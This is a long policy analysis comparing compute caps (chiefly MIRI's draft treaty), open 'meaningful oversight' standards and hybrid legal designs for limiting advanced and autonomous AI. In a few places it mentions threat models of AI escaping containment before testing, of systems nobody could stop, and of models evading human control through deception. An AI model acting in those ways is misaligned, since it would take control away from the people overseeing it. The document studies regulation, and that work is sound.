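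Treaties between rivals offer better precedents for a numerical cap. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite three in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships and required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large ones. A 1974 treaty capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The START treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. They think numerical caps prevent disputes over what general words mean. They concede that these precedents show only that such limits are politically possible, and that an AI agreement might still fail.

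The underlying science also differs. Physicists can work out how much plutonium a bomb needs, but as one of Hernández's readers pointed out, nobody knows the critical mass for AGI.

### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. In November 2025 they published a full draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. It sets three limits on training compute:

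- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 operations for further training ("post-training") of a model that existed before the agreement.
- Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations must declare it in advance and give inspectors access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and the treaty's technical body can monitor the run and pause it.

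Developers could train smaller models without permission, and people could keep using existing models, including those above the cap. The technical body could also make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The cap is one-tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar pause and one-hundredth of California's threshold. It is also below the roughly 4 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025.

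The draft defines superintelligence by outcome, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is close to the wording Hernández criticises. But the parties would assume that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build it, so inspectors would not have to prove what a finished system could do. The draft also leaves less room to dispute what counts as "training", which it defines as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

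MIRI, like Hernández, would prefer to limit capabilities. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that MIRI chose compute because nobody can know what a model can do until after training, when it may be too late to contain it. A developer can calculate a run's compute before starting and is therefore unlikely to exceed the limit by accident. Outsiders can check the figure too, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can monitor.

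The disagreement between Hernández and MIRI depends partly on whether a developer can safely keep a dangerous model for long enough to test it. If it can, a capability threshold applies early enough, because the law can still forbid the model's release. If the model might escape first, or thieves might copy it, the law has to stop the training, and compute is the best measure available at that stage.

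Training compute is a rough measure of capability. MIRI acknowledges that good data and algorithms can make a model more capable than one trained with more compute, and that specialists have not agreed on exactly how to count operations. Algorithmic progress would also make the cap less effective, so the draft restricts research too.

### How long a secret run would take

A cap on training would achieve little if people could easily exceed it in secret. The draft therefore requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

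One H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second in FP16, a 16-bit number format, so 16 of them can perform about 1.58 × 10^16. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 operations would take about 63 million seconds, or 730 days. Real training doesn't reach the chips' full theoretical speed, and at 40% utilisation the run would take five years.

The result also depends on the number format. H100s run about twice as fast in FP8, an 8-bit format, and the draft counts each FP8 operation in full. Scher and colleagues assume FP8 at 50% utilisation, which happens to give the same 730 days as FP16 at full speed.

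| Format and utilisation | Time to 10^22 (approval needed above this) | Time to 10^24 (banned above this) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FP16, 100% | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| FP16, 40% | 18 days | 5 years |
| FP8, 50% | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| FP8, 40% | 9 days | 2.5 years |

Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore pass the lower threshold within weeks but would need years to reach the cap. Linking ten such clusters without any loss of speed would cut 730 days to 73. The draft forbids owners to link small clusters, but MIRI admits that inspectors probably could not monitor clusters of this size reliably. MIRI claims only that someone "might" detect even a two-year run.

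### Setting a cap without knowing the danger level

The main objection to the cap is that 10^24 may be the wrong number. MIRI calls its choice a gamble and says nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could automate AI research. Empirical "scaling laws" relate a model's training compute to how well it predicts text, but it is hard to infer particular abilities from better prediction, and the laws assume that algorithms and data stay the same.

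MIRI replies that not knowing where the danger begins is a reason to set a low cap, just as a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead should brake. It therefore set the cap below the best models of 2025, which it considered not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, and left a margin for better algorithms.

The analogy of a cliff in fog will persuade only people who already believe there is a cliff. It also doesn't explain why the cap should be 10^24 rather than 10^23. The choice rests on a judgement that models of about that size, built with 2025 algorithms, appeared safe. MIRI accepts that a cap set too low would waste a huge amount of value. How much waste is tolerable depends on the chance of disaster. Scher and colleagues argue from a 10% chance of human extinction, and someone who thinks the chance is close to zero will tolerate much less waste.

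A compute cap in roughly the right place could still be useful to two rival powers. Each needs to know that the other has stopped, so they may do better with a crude limit that both can check than with a subtler one they would argue about. In this respect a cap resembles Hart's example of driving on one side of the road, although the exact choice matters more for a cap.

### Whether compute has anything to do with autonomy

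Critics can also object that compute doesn't measure autonomy, since a weather-forecasting model may take more compute to train than an unattended agent. A defender of the cap can reply that it limits which systems could ever become highly autonomous, because an agent needs considerable ability to plan, recover from its mistakes and keep working for days without help. If nobody may train models above the cap, it matters less how much freedom users give them. Users also cannot add 10^24 operations of training by changing a setting, whereas they can switch off approval requests months after a model's release, as many of Claude Code's users do.

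This reply works fairly well for a law against superintelligence, where the worry is a system that nobody could stop, but less well for a law against AI acting without human approval. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, according to Scher and colleagues, and had openly released many of them. Their draft would let a company connect one of these models to customers' bank accounts and leave it unsupervised for a month. The draft would limit further training, but new instructions and tools do not count as training. To prevent this, a legislature would have to limit running time or particular acts instead.

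## The case for open standards

A ban on running agents "without meaningful human oversight" could cover unattended agents with models of any size, including those that a compute cap misses. Nobody could say in advance exactly what such a ban would cover, but supporters of open standards regard that as normal because much of criminal law has similarly imprecise boundaries.

### Crimes that depend on judgement

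A fuzzy boundary does not rule out a ban on AI autonomy, even one with penalties as heavy as those in the UK bill. Whether a killing is murder depends on what the killer intended, and sometimes on whether he had reasonable grounds to think the victim was about to kill him. Juries regularly decide such cases, although nobody can observe an intention and no statute puts a number on "reasonable grounds". English law defines dangerous driving as driving far below the standard of a competent and careful driver, and someone who kills by driving like that can go to prison for life.

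The comparison with murder is imperfect because everyone knows what it is to kill someone. A prosecutor might prove that a developer intended to build AGI, but the jury would still have to know what AGI is. A laboratory could say that it was building a general-purpose scientist and had deliberately made it bad at pursuing goals. Widening the definition to cover that system would also cover more harmless research tools. Dangerous driving is a closer parallel because the forbidden conduct is open-ended, but most jurors know from experience what careful driving looks like, and few have supervised an AI agent.

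An open-ended ban might also work without many convictions. Researchers usually want to publish and to do work their society approves of, so a law against building AGI could deter many of them. It would do less to stop a determined group, which might evade it. An intelligence agency working in secret, for example, would not expect to publish its work anyway. Strong encryption software also spread abroad when American export controls made it illegal to send it there.

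### Definitions that misfire

Some legal scholars think that precise definitions of AI will keep failing, however carefully they are drafted. In *You Might Be a Robot*, Casey and Lemley (2020) argue that there may be no "right" definition of a robot or of AI, because the technology is too varied and changes too fast. Insurance Journal (2019) retells some of their examples. Some US states require every car to have a driver, which made sense when only people could drive, so companies testing self-driving cars have to put someone in the driver's seat. A cybersecurity statute from the 1980s protects "federal interest computers", a term that now technically covers many refrigerators.

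A California law on bots comes close to a legal test for autonomy. It covers automated online accounts if all or substantially all of their actions or posts "are not the result of a person". Casey and Lemley object that this definition is so broad that owning a smartphone might make someone a bot. *I Smell a Bot*, an article in the Houston Law Review, calls it fairly narrow because it goes by an account's appearance and ignores what kind of software runs the account.

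Exact wording has not worked much better. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* discusses the proposed GUARD Act of 2026, which identifies certain robots by their use of "2 or 4 articulated limbs", so a robot with six legs would fall outside that definition. The same article notes that ISO 8373:2021, an international standard for robotics vocabulary, gives little guidance on how to assess a robot's autonomy.

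Casey and Lemley mainly advise regulating behaviour instead of things, or "verbs, not nouns". Congress did this in 2016 when it acted against software that buys up concert tickets. The law forbids getting around the security checks on ticket sites and never defines a "scalper bot". If a law must distinguish between robots and people, Casey and Lemley want courts to do it case by case, using six functional criteria. They call this "Turing's Razor", after the computer scientist Alan Turing, who proposed judging a machine by whether anyone could tell its behaviour from a person's. Where a fixed definition is unavoidable, they want regulators to write it and replace it often.

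A limit on autonomy could follow the advice about verbs and forbid an AI system from moving customers' money without a human decision. The drafter would not have to define "agent", but a court would still have to interpret "without a human decision", which describes how the act came about. The advice helps even less with a ban on development, since a system in training has not done anything yet. The refrigerator example is also evidence against open wording, because the term that covered the refrigerators was too general. A definition that a regulator rewrites every year is still a rule, even if each version is short-lived.

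### Letting judges adapt old law

In *Law Proofing the Future* (Harvard Journal on Legislation, 17 January 2026), Gregory M. Dickinson defends general law more broadly, arguing that judges can usually fit new technology into existing law one case at a time. ChatGPT, for example, falsely stated that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery. No human wrote the words, but defamation law never required a human author. In such a case, a court can ask whether the company designed the system carelessly, or left the statement up after learning it was false.

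Dickinson thinks older law can also cope when nobody can explain why a machine failed. If an accident is of a kind that normally happens only through carelessness, a court can presume that the defendant was careless and make the defendant prove otherwise. He contrasts this flexibility with early statutes in many American states that barred anyone under eighteen from operating a lift that travelled faster than 200 feet per minute (about 2.3 miles per hour).

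Bennett Moses, in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, makes a similar point about murder, which is the same crime whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. But Bennett Moses has also argued that technology-neutral wording is not enough to keep a statute working as technology changes, and that the institutions around the statute matter more.

Supporters of a ban can use only part of Dickinson's argument. He wants new technology to be allowed until it demonstrably causes harm, so he would presumably object to any special ban on AI autonomy, however it was worded.

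### Two railway crossings

American law students learn the danger of fixing a standard too early from two cases about level crossings. In *Baltimore & Ohio R.R. v. Goodman* (1927), a widow sued the railway after a train killed her husband in his truck. He had slowed to five or six miles an hour, but by her account a building hid the line until he was about 20 feet from the first rail, and the train was going at least 60. Juries usually decide whether someone took reasonable care, and this one found for her. The US Supreme Court reversed the judgment. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure that no train is close must stop and get out of his vehicle, and that when a standard of conduct is clear, the courts should lay it down "once for all".

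The *Goodman* rule lasted less than seven years. John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, stopped at a railway crossing where parked box cars blocked his view. He listened, heard no bell or whistle, and drove on, and a passenger train hit him on the main track. The lower courts rejected his claim because of *Goodman*, but the US Supreme Court reversed them in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934).

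Justice Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that getting out of the truck to look was likely to be futile and "sometimes even dangerous". A train at 30 miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in thirty seconds, so one could appear just as Pokora turned his back to return to the truck. If he left the truck on the first track, the box cars might roll into it. If he left it by the kerb, whatever he saw would be out of date by the time he drove across. Cardozo relied on examples like these, without accident figures, and accepted that getting out might help on a level, open stretch. He limited *Goodman* and left a jury to judge Pokora's conduct.

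Cardozo urged particular caution about rules with "no background of experience" behind them. Careful drivers did not normally get out of their cars at railroad crossings, so Holmes had imposed a precaution that hardly anyone had tried. A law requiring a person to approve every action of an AI agent might repeat this mistake, and it could encourage people to approve actions without checking them. Under a standard, a company could argue that watching the agent and stepping in when needed, as experienced Claude Code users tend to do, was a better form of supervision. Cardozo's warning would apply less strongly once the people who run agents had settled habits, because a court could then base a rule on what careful operators do.

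### Substance over form in tax law

Hernández used tax avoidance to show what company lawyers would do to a vaguely worded ban, but the UK Parliament responded to tax avoidance by adding a vaguely worded clause. When a clause is based on the substance of a scheme, a court can apply it to schemes that obey every exact rule on paper, including ones no drafter had imagined.

The UK clause is the general anti-abuse rule (GAAR) in the *Finance Act 2013*. For it to apply, it must first be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was a main purpose of the arrangement. Pinsent Masons' *The UK's general anti-abuse rule* describes this as a low threshold. Second, the arrangement must be "abusive", meaning that it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" under the relevant tax law. The court considers all the circumstances, including whether the scheme uses contrived steps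 or exploits a gap in the legislation. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, must prove the abuse.

The repeated "reasonable" makes the test narrower than it looks. Tax Journal's *Draft GAAR double reasonableness test* (2012) quotes an HMRC official, Chris Davidson, who explained that the question is whether an arrangement *can be regarded* as reasonable, which is easier to satisfy than being reasonable. If an employer pays bonuses in gold bars that staff sell for cash the same afternoon, and the gold serves no purpose except to make wages look like something else, HMRC has a strong case. But a judge who merely disliked an ordinary pension contribution could not call it abusive, because many sensible people would defend it.

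A ban on AI autonomy could copy this structure and forbid running an agent when nobody could reasonably regard the human involvement as meaningful. An employee's approval of forty unread requests would fail that test, but a company's weekly review of its logs might pass. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) describe systems that seem to involve human judgement but do not, which resemble the gold bars. Clause 6(3) of the UK bill arguably lets a manager's ten-second sign-off count as approval, but a court applying a substance test could disregard the sign-off.

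Businesses had long feared a clause like the GAAR because, according to *The GAAR*, a briefing by the law firm Macfarlanes, they would have to guess "what Parliament would have done". Tax Journal's *Examining HMRC's GAAR guidance* (2013) reports that the guidance rejects an older judicial view that taxpayers may use their ingenuity to cut their bills "by any lawful means". A company can therefore follow every specific tax rule and still lose its case. The penalty is financial, whereas a developer who misjudged a similar clause in the UK bill could go to prison. The GAAR also supplements a long tax code of exact rules, so it is better evidence for using a standard as a backstop than for using a standard alone.

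### How a standard hardens

Court decisions could clarify what "meaningful oversight" requires, as they can with a landlord's duty to provide "habitable" flats. The first court might hold that a weekly review of the logs was not enough. A second might accept hourly checks by someone with the power to stop the agent. After twenty decisions, a lawyer could tell most clients whether their oversight met the standard, even if Parliament had not amended the statute.

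A single decision doesn't make clear which of its facts mattered. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart compares precedent to a child learning to take off his hat in church by watching an adult. The child cannot tell from the example whether he must do it slowly, or put the hat under his seat. A developer who read the decision about weekly reviews would likewise need more cases to learn whether the court objected to the interval, the number of actions or the reviewer's lack of power.

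By 1934 state courts had decided so many level-crossing cases that Cardozo could contrast Pennsylvania's fixed duty to stop with the majority view, which usually left the question to the jury. Advanced AI probably will not produce as many cases. Few companies build the most capable systems, some disputes would end in settlements that set no precedent, and criminal juries do not usually explain their verdicts. Courts have interpreted phrases such as "human intervention" in other laws, but a handful of prosecutions over ten years would do little to clarify "meaningful", and a ruling on an agent that took forty actions a day might offer little guidance on one that took forty thousand.

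Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that automated legal search makes standards more attractive because it makes it easier to find out what the law requires. Such search helps only once courts have decided enough cases.

Tax officials have used published guidance as a partial substitute for precedent. HMRC (2017) gives worked examples of when an arrangement might count as abusive, and HMRC (2020) explains that courts must take HMRC's guidance into account where an independent advisory panel has approved it. An AI regulator could similarly publish examples of adequate and inadequate supervision, which would start to make the standard more precise before anyone went to court.

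### Acting before the harm

Courts usually apply a standard after something has gone wrong. This is tolerable when they can repair the damage, as they partly can when a chatbot defames a mayor, but they could not repair it if an unsupervised agent helped someone release a deadly virus. Hernández made the same objection to bans defined by outcome.

Supporters reply that officials can apply a standard early. A regulator can ask whether a company's oversight is meaningful before granting it a licence, an inspector can issue a suspension notice, and a judge can grant an injunction. The GAAR already works partly in this way. An officer who reasonably believes the rule may apply can issue a provisional notice before the full procedure is complete (HMRC, 2021). The notice must identify the arrangement and the tax adjustments, and set out the taxpayer's rights of appeal. An AI regulator with a similar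 power could suspend an agent that it reasonably believed nobody was supervising, and argue the point with the company afterwards.

Injunctions may be harder to use. Lemley and Casey (2019), writing about legal remedies for robots, warn that ordering a robot not to behave in a certain way will often be difficult, and ordering it to do something perhaps harder. A court could more easily order the company to switch the whole system off, if the company still controlled every copy.

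Early enforcement moves the uncertainty to an official, who has to decide what "meaningful" requires with less evidence, because nothing has gone wrong yet. The developer may be better off, since a licence gives it an answer before it acts, but the public has to rely on an official who may know less about the system than the applicant does. Dickinson worries that regulators in this position turn to the largest companies for expertise and end up with rules that suit those companies. Appeals correct only some of the mistakes. A company will challenge a suspension it thinks is wrong, but outsiders will rarely know enough to challenge a licence the regulator should have refused.

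The burden of proof may then matter more than the wording. Under the same requirement of "meaningful" oversight, a doubtful system can keep running if the regulator has to prove that its oversight is inadequate, as HMRC has to prove abuse, but has to wait if the developer has to prove that its oversight is adequate.

Licensing also needs a test for who must apply. If the law required a licence for any system that might lack meaningful oversight, each developer would first have to judge its own oversight, and a careless or dishonest one would decide it did not need a licence.

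## The case for combining a number with a standard

A numerical threshold can settle who needs a licence, which an open standard does badly. A law could require a licence from anyone who runs more than 100 AI agents at once, and leave officials to judge whether each applicant's oversight is meaningful. Because the licence requirement would depend on a count of agents, a careless developer could no longer decide for itself that the law didn't apply.

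Lawmakers can combine numbers and standards in four main ways. The number can create a rebuttable presumption, or it can be one of two tests, either of which is sufficient. It can define a safe harbour, meaning specified conduct that the law guarantees will count as compliance. Or the statute can set a general standard and let a regulator supply the numbers.

### A number that shifts the burden of proof

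The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes the most capable general-purpose models as having "systemic risk". Article 51 puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and creates a rebuttable presumption that it has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model is still legal, but its provider has extra duties, such as evaluating it and reporting serious incidents.

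A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue to the European Commission, the EU's executive, that the model is an exception. For example, the provider might have wasted most of its compute on a training method that failed, leaving a model that performs no better than much smaller ones. Under Article 52, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, the Commission must reject the argument if the provider has not substantiated it sufficiently. The provider therefore bears the burden of proof, and it also has most of the evidence.

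A ban on AI autonomy could use a presumption for the same reason. A developer knows how its engineers review an agent's work, while a regulator would have to find out. If the law presumed excessive autonomy above some number, the regulator would only have to prove that the agent exceeded it, and the developer would have to produce its records or lose the case.

Clause 13(3) of the UK bill gives numbers less weight than a presumption would, because ministers' test thresholds would not be conclusive evidence of a "material improvement". Even if the developer offered no defence, a court could find the test unconvincing, whereas under a presumption the developer would lose. The thresholds might matter more than this suggests, because clause 8(2) of ControlAI's draft presumes a substantial risk of developing superintelligence wherever someone's work has led to a material improvement. If a test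 score helped to prove the improvement, the court would then have to presume the risk. Clause 8(2) doesn't specify whether the defendant may rebut that presumption.

Presumptions fit criminal law badly because the prosecution normally has to prove every element of an offence. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a homicide conviction because jurors could have understood the judge's instruction as shifting the burden of proof to the defendant. The judge had told them that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. An American ban could more safely use a presumption to refuse a licence or suspend a system than to convict a developer.

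The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left this scheme in place. The amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changes Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them, and it keeps the Commission's power to update the 10^25 figure. On 2 August, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Enforcement is too recent to show how the presumption works in practice.

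### "Or" and "and"

The Commission can also classify a model that used fewer than 10^25 operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It considers seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. One criterion mentions the model's level of autonomy. Either the number or the Commission's judgement is enough to classify a model, so the Commission can catch a small model that performs like a large one without having to assess every large model before any duties apply.

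California's legislature considered a similar design in SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of large models, and then reversed it. The version the state Senate passed in May covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, explains in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* that this second test was an attempt to "future-proof" the bill against better algorithms.

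The final version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), replaced the capability test with a cost floor. To be covered, a model now had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

The May version of the bill was likelier to cover too many models, because it would have covered more of them as algorithms improved. Once the legislature replaced "or" with "and", the bill was likelier to cover too few, because it would have covered fewer as compute got cheaper. The cost floor made no difference at first, since a run of 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million anyway. But if the price of that run had started at exactly $100 million and then fallen tenfold, a developer could have used up to 10^27 operations before the bill covered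 its model.

In a hypothetical group of 100 AI systems, 10 are dangerous. A numerical threshold catches 6 of the dangerous systems and 9 harmless ones, while a standard catches 7 of the dangerous systems and 5 harmless ones.

| Design | Dangerous systems caught (of 10) | Harmless systems caught (of 90) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number alone | 6 | 9 |
| Standard alone | 7 | 5 |
| Either is sufficient | 7 to 10 | 9 to 14 |
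| Both are necessary | 3 to 6 | 0 to 5 |

The ranges depend on how much the two tests overlap. A legislature that mainly fears a catastrophe has reason to prohibit systems that meet either test, while one that mainly fears stifling research has reason to prohibit only those that meet both.

A law can also require both a number and a standard less obviously. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". One such harm was mass casualties caused by a model that acted with "limited human oversight" and did something that would be a crime if a human did it. This standard applied only to models above a numerical threshold, so the bill would not have covered a dangerous model below it, however badly its owner supervised it. A licence requirement that starts at 100 agents has the same gap, because someone with 99 agents doesn't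 need a licence.

The word "limited" in SB 1047 also covers more cases than "no meaningful" oversight, the phrase in the law California enacted a year later. A person who checks one action in a hundred provides limited oversight, but a court might still call it meaningful.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour uses a number to mark conduct that is safe for the company, and leaves everything else to the standard. Rule 10b-18 in American securities law is a well-known example. It protects a company that buys back its own shares from some claims of price manipulation if, among other conditions, its daily purchases generally stay within 25% of the average trading volume. Buying more is not automatically illegal, but the company loses this protection.

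The 2026 amendments to the AI Act contain a safe harbour that doesn't use a number. A high-risk AI system now counts as meeting the Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions in a separate EU law on the cybersecurity of digital products.

A ban on running agents without meaningful oversight could automatically treat a company as compliant if each reviewer supervises no more than ten agents, spends at least two minutes on every important decision and can stop all the agents at once. A cautious company could meet these conditions to be sure of complying, while one with an unusual but effective method of supervision could still argue that its oversight is meaningful.

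A law could set two numbers, a lower one for a safe harbour and a higher one for a presumption against the company. For example, companies with fewer than ten agents per reviewer would be safe, those with more than 100 would have to prove that their oversight was real, and the regulator would have to prove its case against those in between.

The UK bill has no safe harbour. Failing to take the prescribed precautions can count against a developer, but taking them all does not guarantee an acquittal. Clause 8(4) requires the court to consider warnings the developer ignored and any further precautions it took. Drafters who fear superintelligence may want this, because a guarantee based on today's precautions could protect someone who builds a dangerous system by a method nobody foresaw. But without a guarantee, even a careful developer cannot be sure it is within the law.

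### General words from the legislature, figures from a regulator

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, combined a general standard with a numerical threshold. It described "dual-use foundation models" as models with high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as evading human control through deception. It also told the Department of Commerce to define technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until the department did so, the reporting requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

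The Institute for Law and AI thinks pairing a statute with an agency's definition can offer "the best of both worlds". A statute is hard to pass, but it has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court. An agency usually has more technical expertise and can change a definition more easily. In a ban on AI autonomy, the legislature could prohibit running agents without meaningful oversight, and an agency could decide how many agents one person may supervise this year.

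SB 1047 gave its regulator less freedom. From 2027 a state agency would have set the compute figure, but the $100 million floor was part of the statute, and the agency could not have replaced compute with a better measure. The 10^26 figure would have stayed in force until the agency adopted a new one. A ban that left its figures to a regulator without such a default might have no usable limit for years if the regulator did not act.

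How quickly a regulator can change a figure depends on the legal system. American agencies normally have to publish a proposal, take comments and respond to them, which takes several months to several years. White House review of important rules typically adds several more months. In the EU, a new threshold from the Commission takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. Under the UK bill, ministers' thresholds would become law unless Parliament voted against them. Ministers would also have to publish their reasons for the prescribed precautions, including why they think the precautions restrict no more than necessary, and review them at least every six months.

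Delegation can also fail in court. A US energy statute covers "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Department of Energy interpreted this as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. They lost in 2011 because courts then had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so a judge today might decide for herself what "small" means. If Congress banned agents without "meaningful" oversight and a department announced that this meant one reviewer for every fifty agents, companies could bring a similar challenge. The institute advises Congress to explicitly authorise the agency to define the term.

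Regulators can also be late. In the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, EU legislators partly blamed delays in preparing technical standards for a heavier burden on companies than expected. They postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Companies can tolerate such a delay when the law regulates ordinary products, but a ban on dangerous autonomy would give less protection if it could not start until the technical details were finished.

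### Principles first, rules later

Regulators who don't yet know enough to set a number can start with a standard and add numbers over time. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend this approach for the safety duties of frontier developers. Developers would first have to follow high-level principles, although some requirements could be specific from the start. Regulators and third parties would closely monitor how developers complied, and governments would urgently build regulators' capacity. As regulators learned which practices worked, the law would probably rely more on rules.

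A ban on autonomy might start with a rule that somebody must always be able to stop an agent, since that is fairly easy to check. The requirement for meaningful review could remain a standard until regulators had seen many companies try to meet it. Under the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, a company can offer commitments when the AI Office investigates certain AI systems, and the office can make them binding. This could turn a vague duty into a precise one for a single company and let the regulator see how it works before applying it to everyone.

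Schuett and colleagues base their advice on seven assumptions, and accept that more rules might be better if these are wrong. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, and that many safety practices are still new. They think developers are best placed to improve those practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest. They also assume that regulators lack expertise and information and are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can handle the uncertainty.

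Most of these assumptions are plausible for agents, because few people have much experience supervising hundreds at once. The last one is less plausible for a criminal ban. A large company can cope with not knowing exactly how a regulator will judge its safety plan, but an engineer who could face life imprisonment has more reason to demand a clear line.

Under this approach, regulators also need time to learn from mistakes. Schuett and colleagues were writing about duties for developers who are allowed to keep building frontier systems, where a regulator can correct an inadequate testing plan the following year. MIRI's draft treaty starts with the number because MIRI thinks there might be no chance to correct the first serious mistake. Whether to start with the number therefore depends on whether one expects the first failure to be irreversible or expects early failures to be small and visible.

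### A hypothetical case: 400 research agents

Suppose a company has 400 AI agents do machine-learning research for 72 hours. During one of those hours, an engineer approves 1,200 of their proposals, spending three seconds on each. The work includes post-training an existing model with 8 × 10^22 operations. The possible limits would give different results for this case.

MIRI's proposed cap of 10^23 operations on post-training would permit the work, because the company has used only 80% of its allowance. The compute that the agents use to plan and write code probably wouldn't count, since it doesn't change a model's parameters. The work would be permitted whether forty engineers or none had reviewed the proposals.

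The company would violate a 24-hour limit on unsupervised work. One hour of approvals leaves 71 hours without any, so even if that hour comes in the middle, the agents run alone for 35.5 hours at a time. But the company could comply by splitting the hour into two evenly spaced half-hour sessions. The agents would then never run alone for more than 23 hours and 40 minutes, and the engineer would still spend only three seconds on each proposal. A legislature could prevent this by counting only real supervision, but then the limit would depend on a standard again.

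The result under clause 6(3) of the UK bill depends on when the engineer gave the approvals. If the engineer approved everything in the last hour, the agents had already chosen methods and passed some material stages without approval, so they had "material autonomy". If the engineer approved all the agents' proposals in the first hour and the agents kept to them, the company could cite the 1,200 logged approvals to argue that the agents had no material autonomy. If the agents changed their methods on the second day, that argument would fail for any new stage.

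Now suppose the law presumes excessive autonomy whenever people spend an average of less than a minute on each proposal. The company would have to show that the review was real. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the engineer could have read about twelve words of each proposal. If many of the proposals were for new training methods, the company would almost certainly lose.

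The company might win if senior researchers had spent the previous two weeks writing a detailed plan, and each proposal only selected a value from a range they had already fixed. Three seconds could then be enough, and the company could produce the plan and examples of values the engineer had rejected.

| Limit | Result | What would change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap of 10^23 operations on post-training | Permitted | More than 2 × 10^22 further operations |
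| 24 hours of unsupervised work | Forbidden | Two half-hour sessions of approvals instead of one hour |
| UK bill, clause 6(3) | Depends on when the engineer approved the proposals | Approval before every material stage |
| Rebuttable presumption below one minute per proposal | Presumed excessive | Evidence that the review was real |

Only the presumption clearly makes the result depend on whether anyone was really supervising the agents. Satisfying it would also take a lot of staff time. If a proper review took five minutes, 1,200 proposals would take 100 hours, so the company would need five engineers working eight hours a day for all three days.

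The company could also try to avoid the presumption by leaving each proposal open on a screen for just over a minute. This would take one engineer a little over 20 hours without improving the review. The law would therefore need to apply the underlying ban on excessive autonomy even to companies that meet the numerical threshold. The regulator could still bring a case against them, but it would have to prove that the review was a sham.

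### When a mixture has the faults of both

Under all four designs, combining a number with a standard can give the law the weaknesses of each, because developers can game the number and then argue about the standard.

A presumption fails in this way when rebuttal becomes routine. Suppose 500 companies trigger it in a year, and 480 rebut it with similar reports from the same few consultants. The number then adds a lot of paperwork, while the standard decides nearly every case. If the regulator has too few staff to read the reports properly, its approval becomes nominal, just like the engineer's. The presumption can also fail if officials reject every rebuttal because that is safer for their careers. The number then works as a bright-line rule, and companies also pay legal fees for rebuttals that cannot succeed.

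The evidence in a rebuttal may also come from tests that the developer designed. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, because providers still partly decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without requiring companies to make them in a particular way. The criticism applies to the argument that follows once a provider has crossed the 10^25 line, though not to the line itself, which legislators chose. A company defending its oversight of agents could choose its tests in the same way.

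If either the number or the standard is enough to bring a system under the rule, the number provides less certainty than it would alone. A developer below 10^25 operations knows that the EU doesn't presume its model to have high-impact capabilities, but not whether the Commission will designate it anyway. A safe harbour has the opposite problem, because a badly chosen number protects companies that don't deserve it. If the law guaranteed compliance for two minutes of review per decision, a company would comply even if its engineer spent those two minutes looking at a phone. When a regulator sets the figures, companies may have to wait years for them and then challenge them in court.

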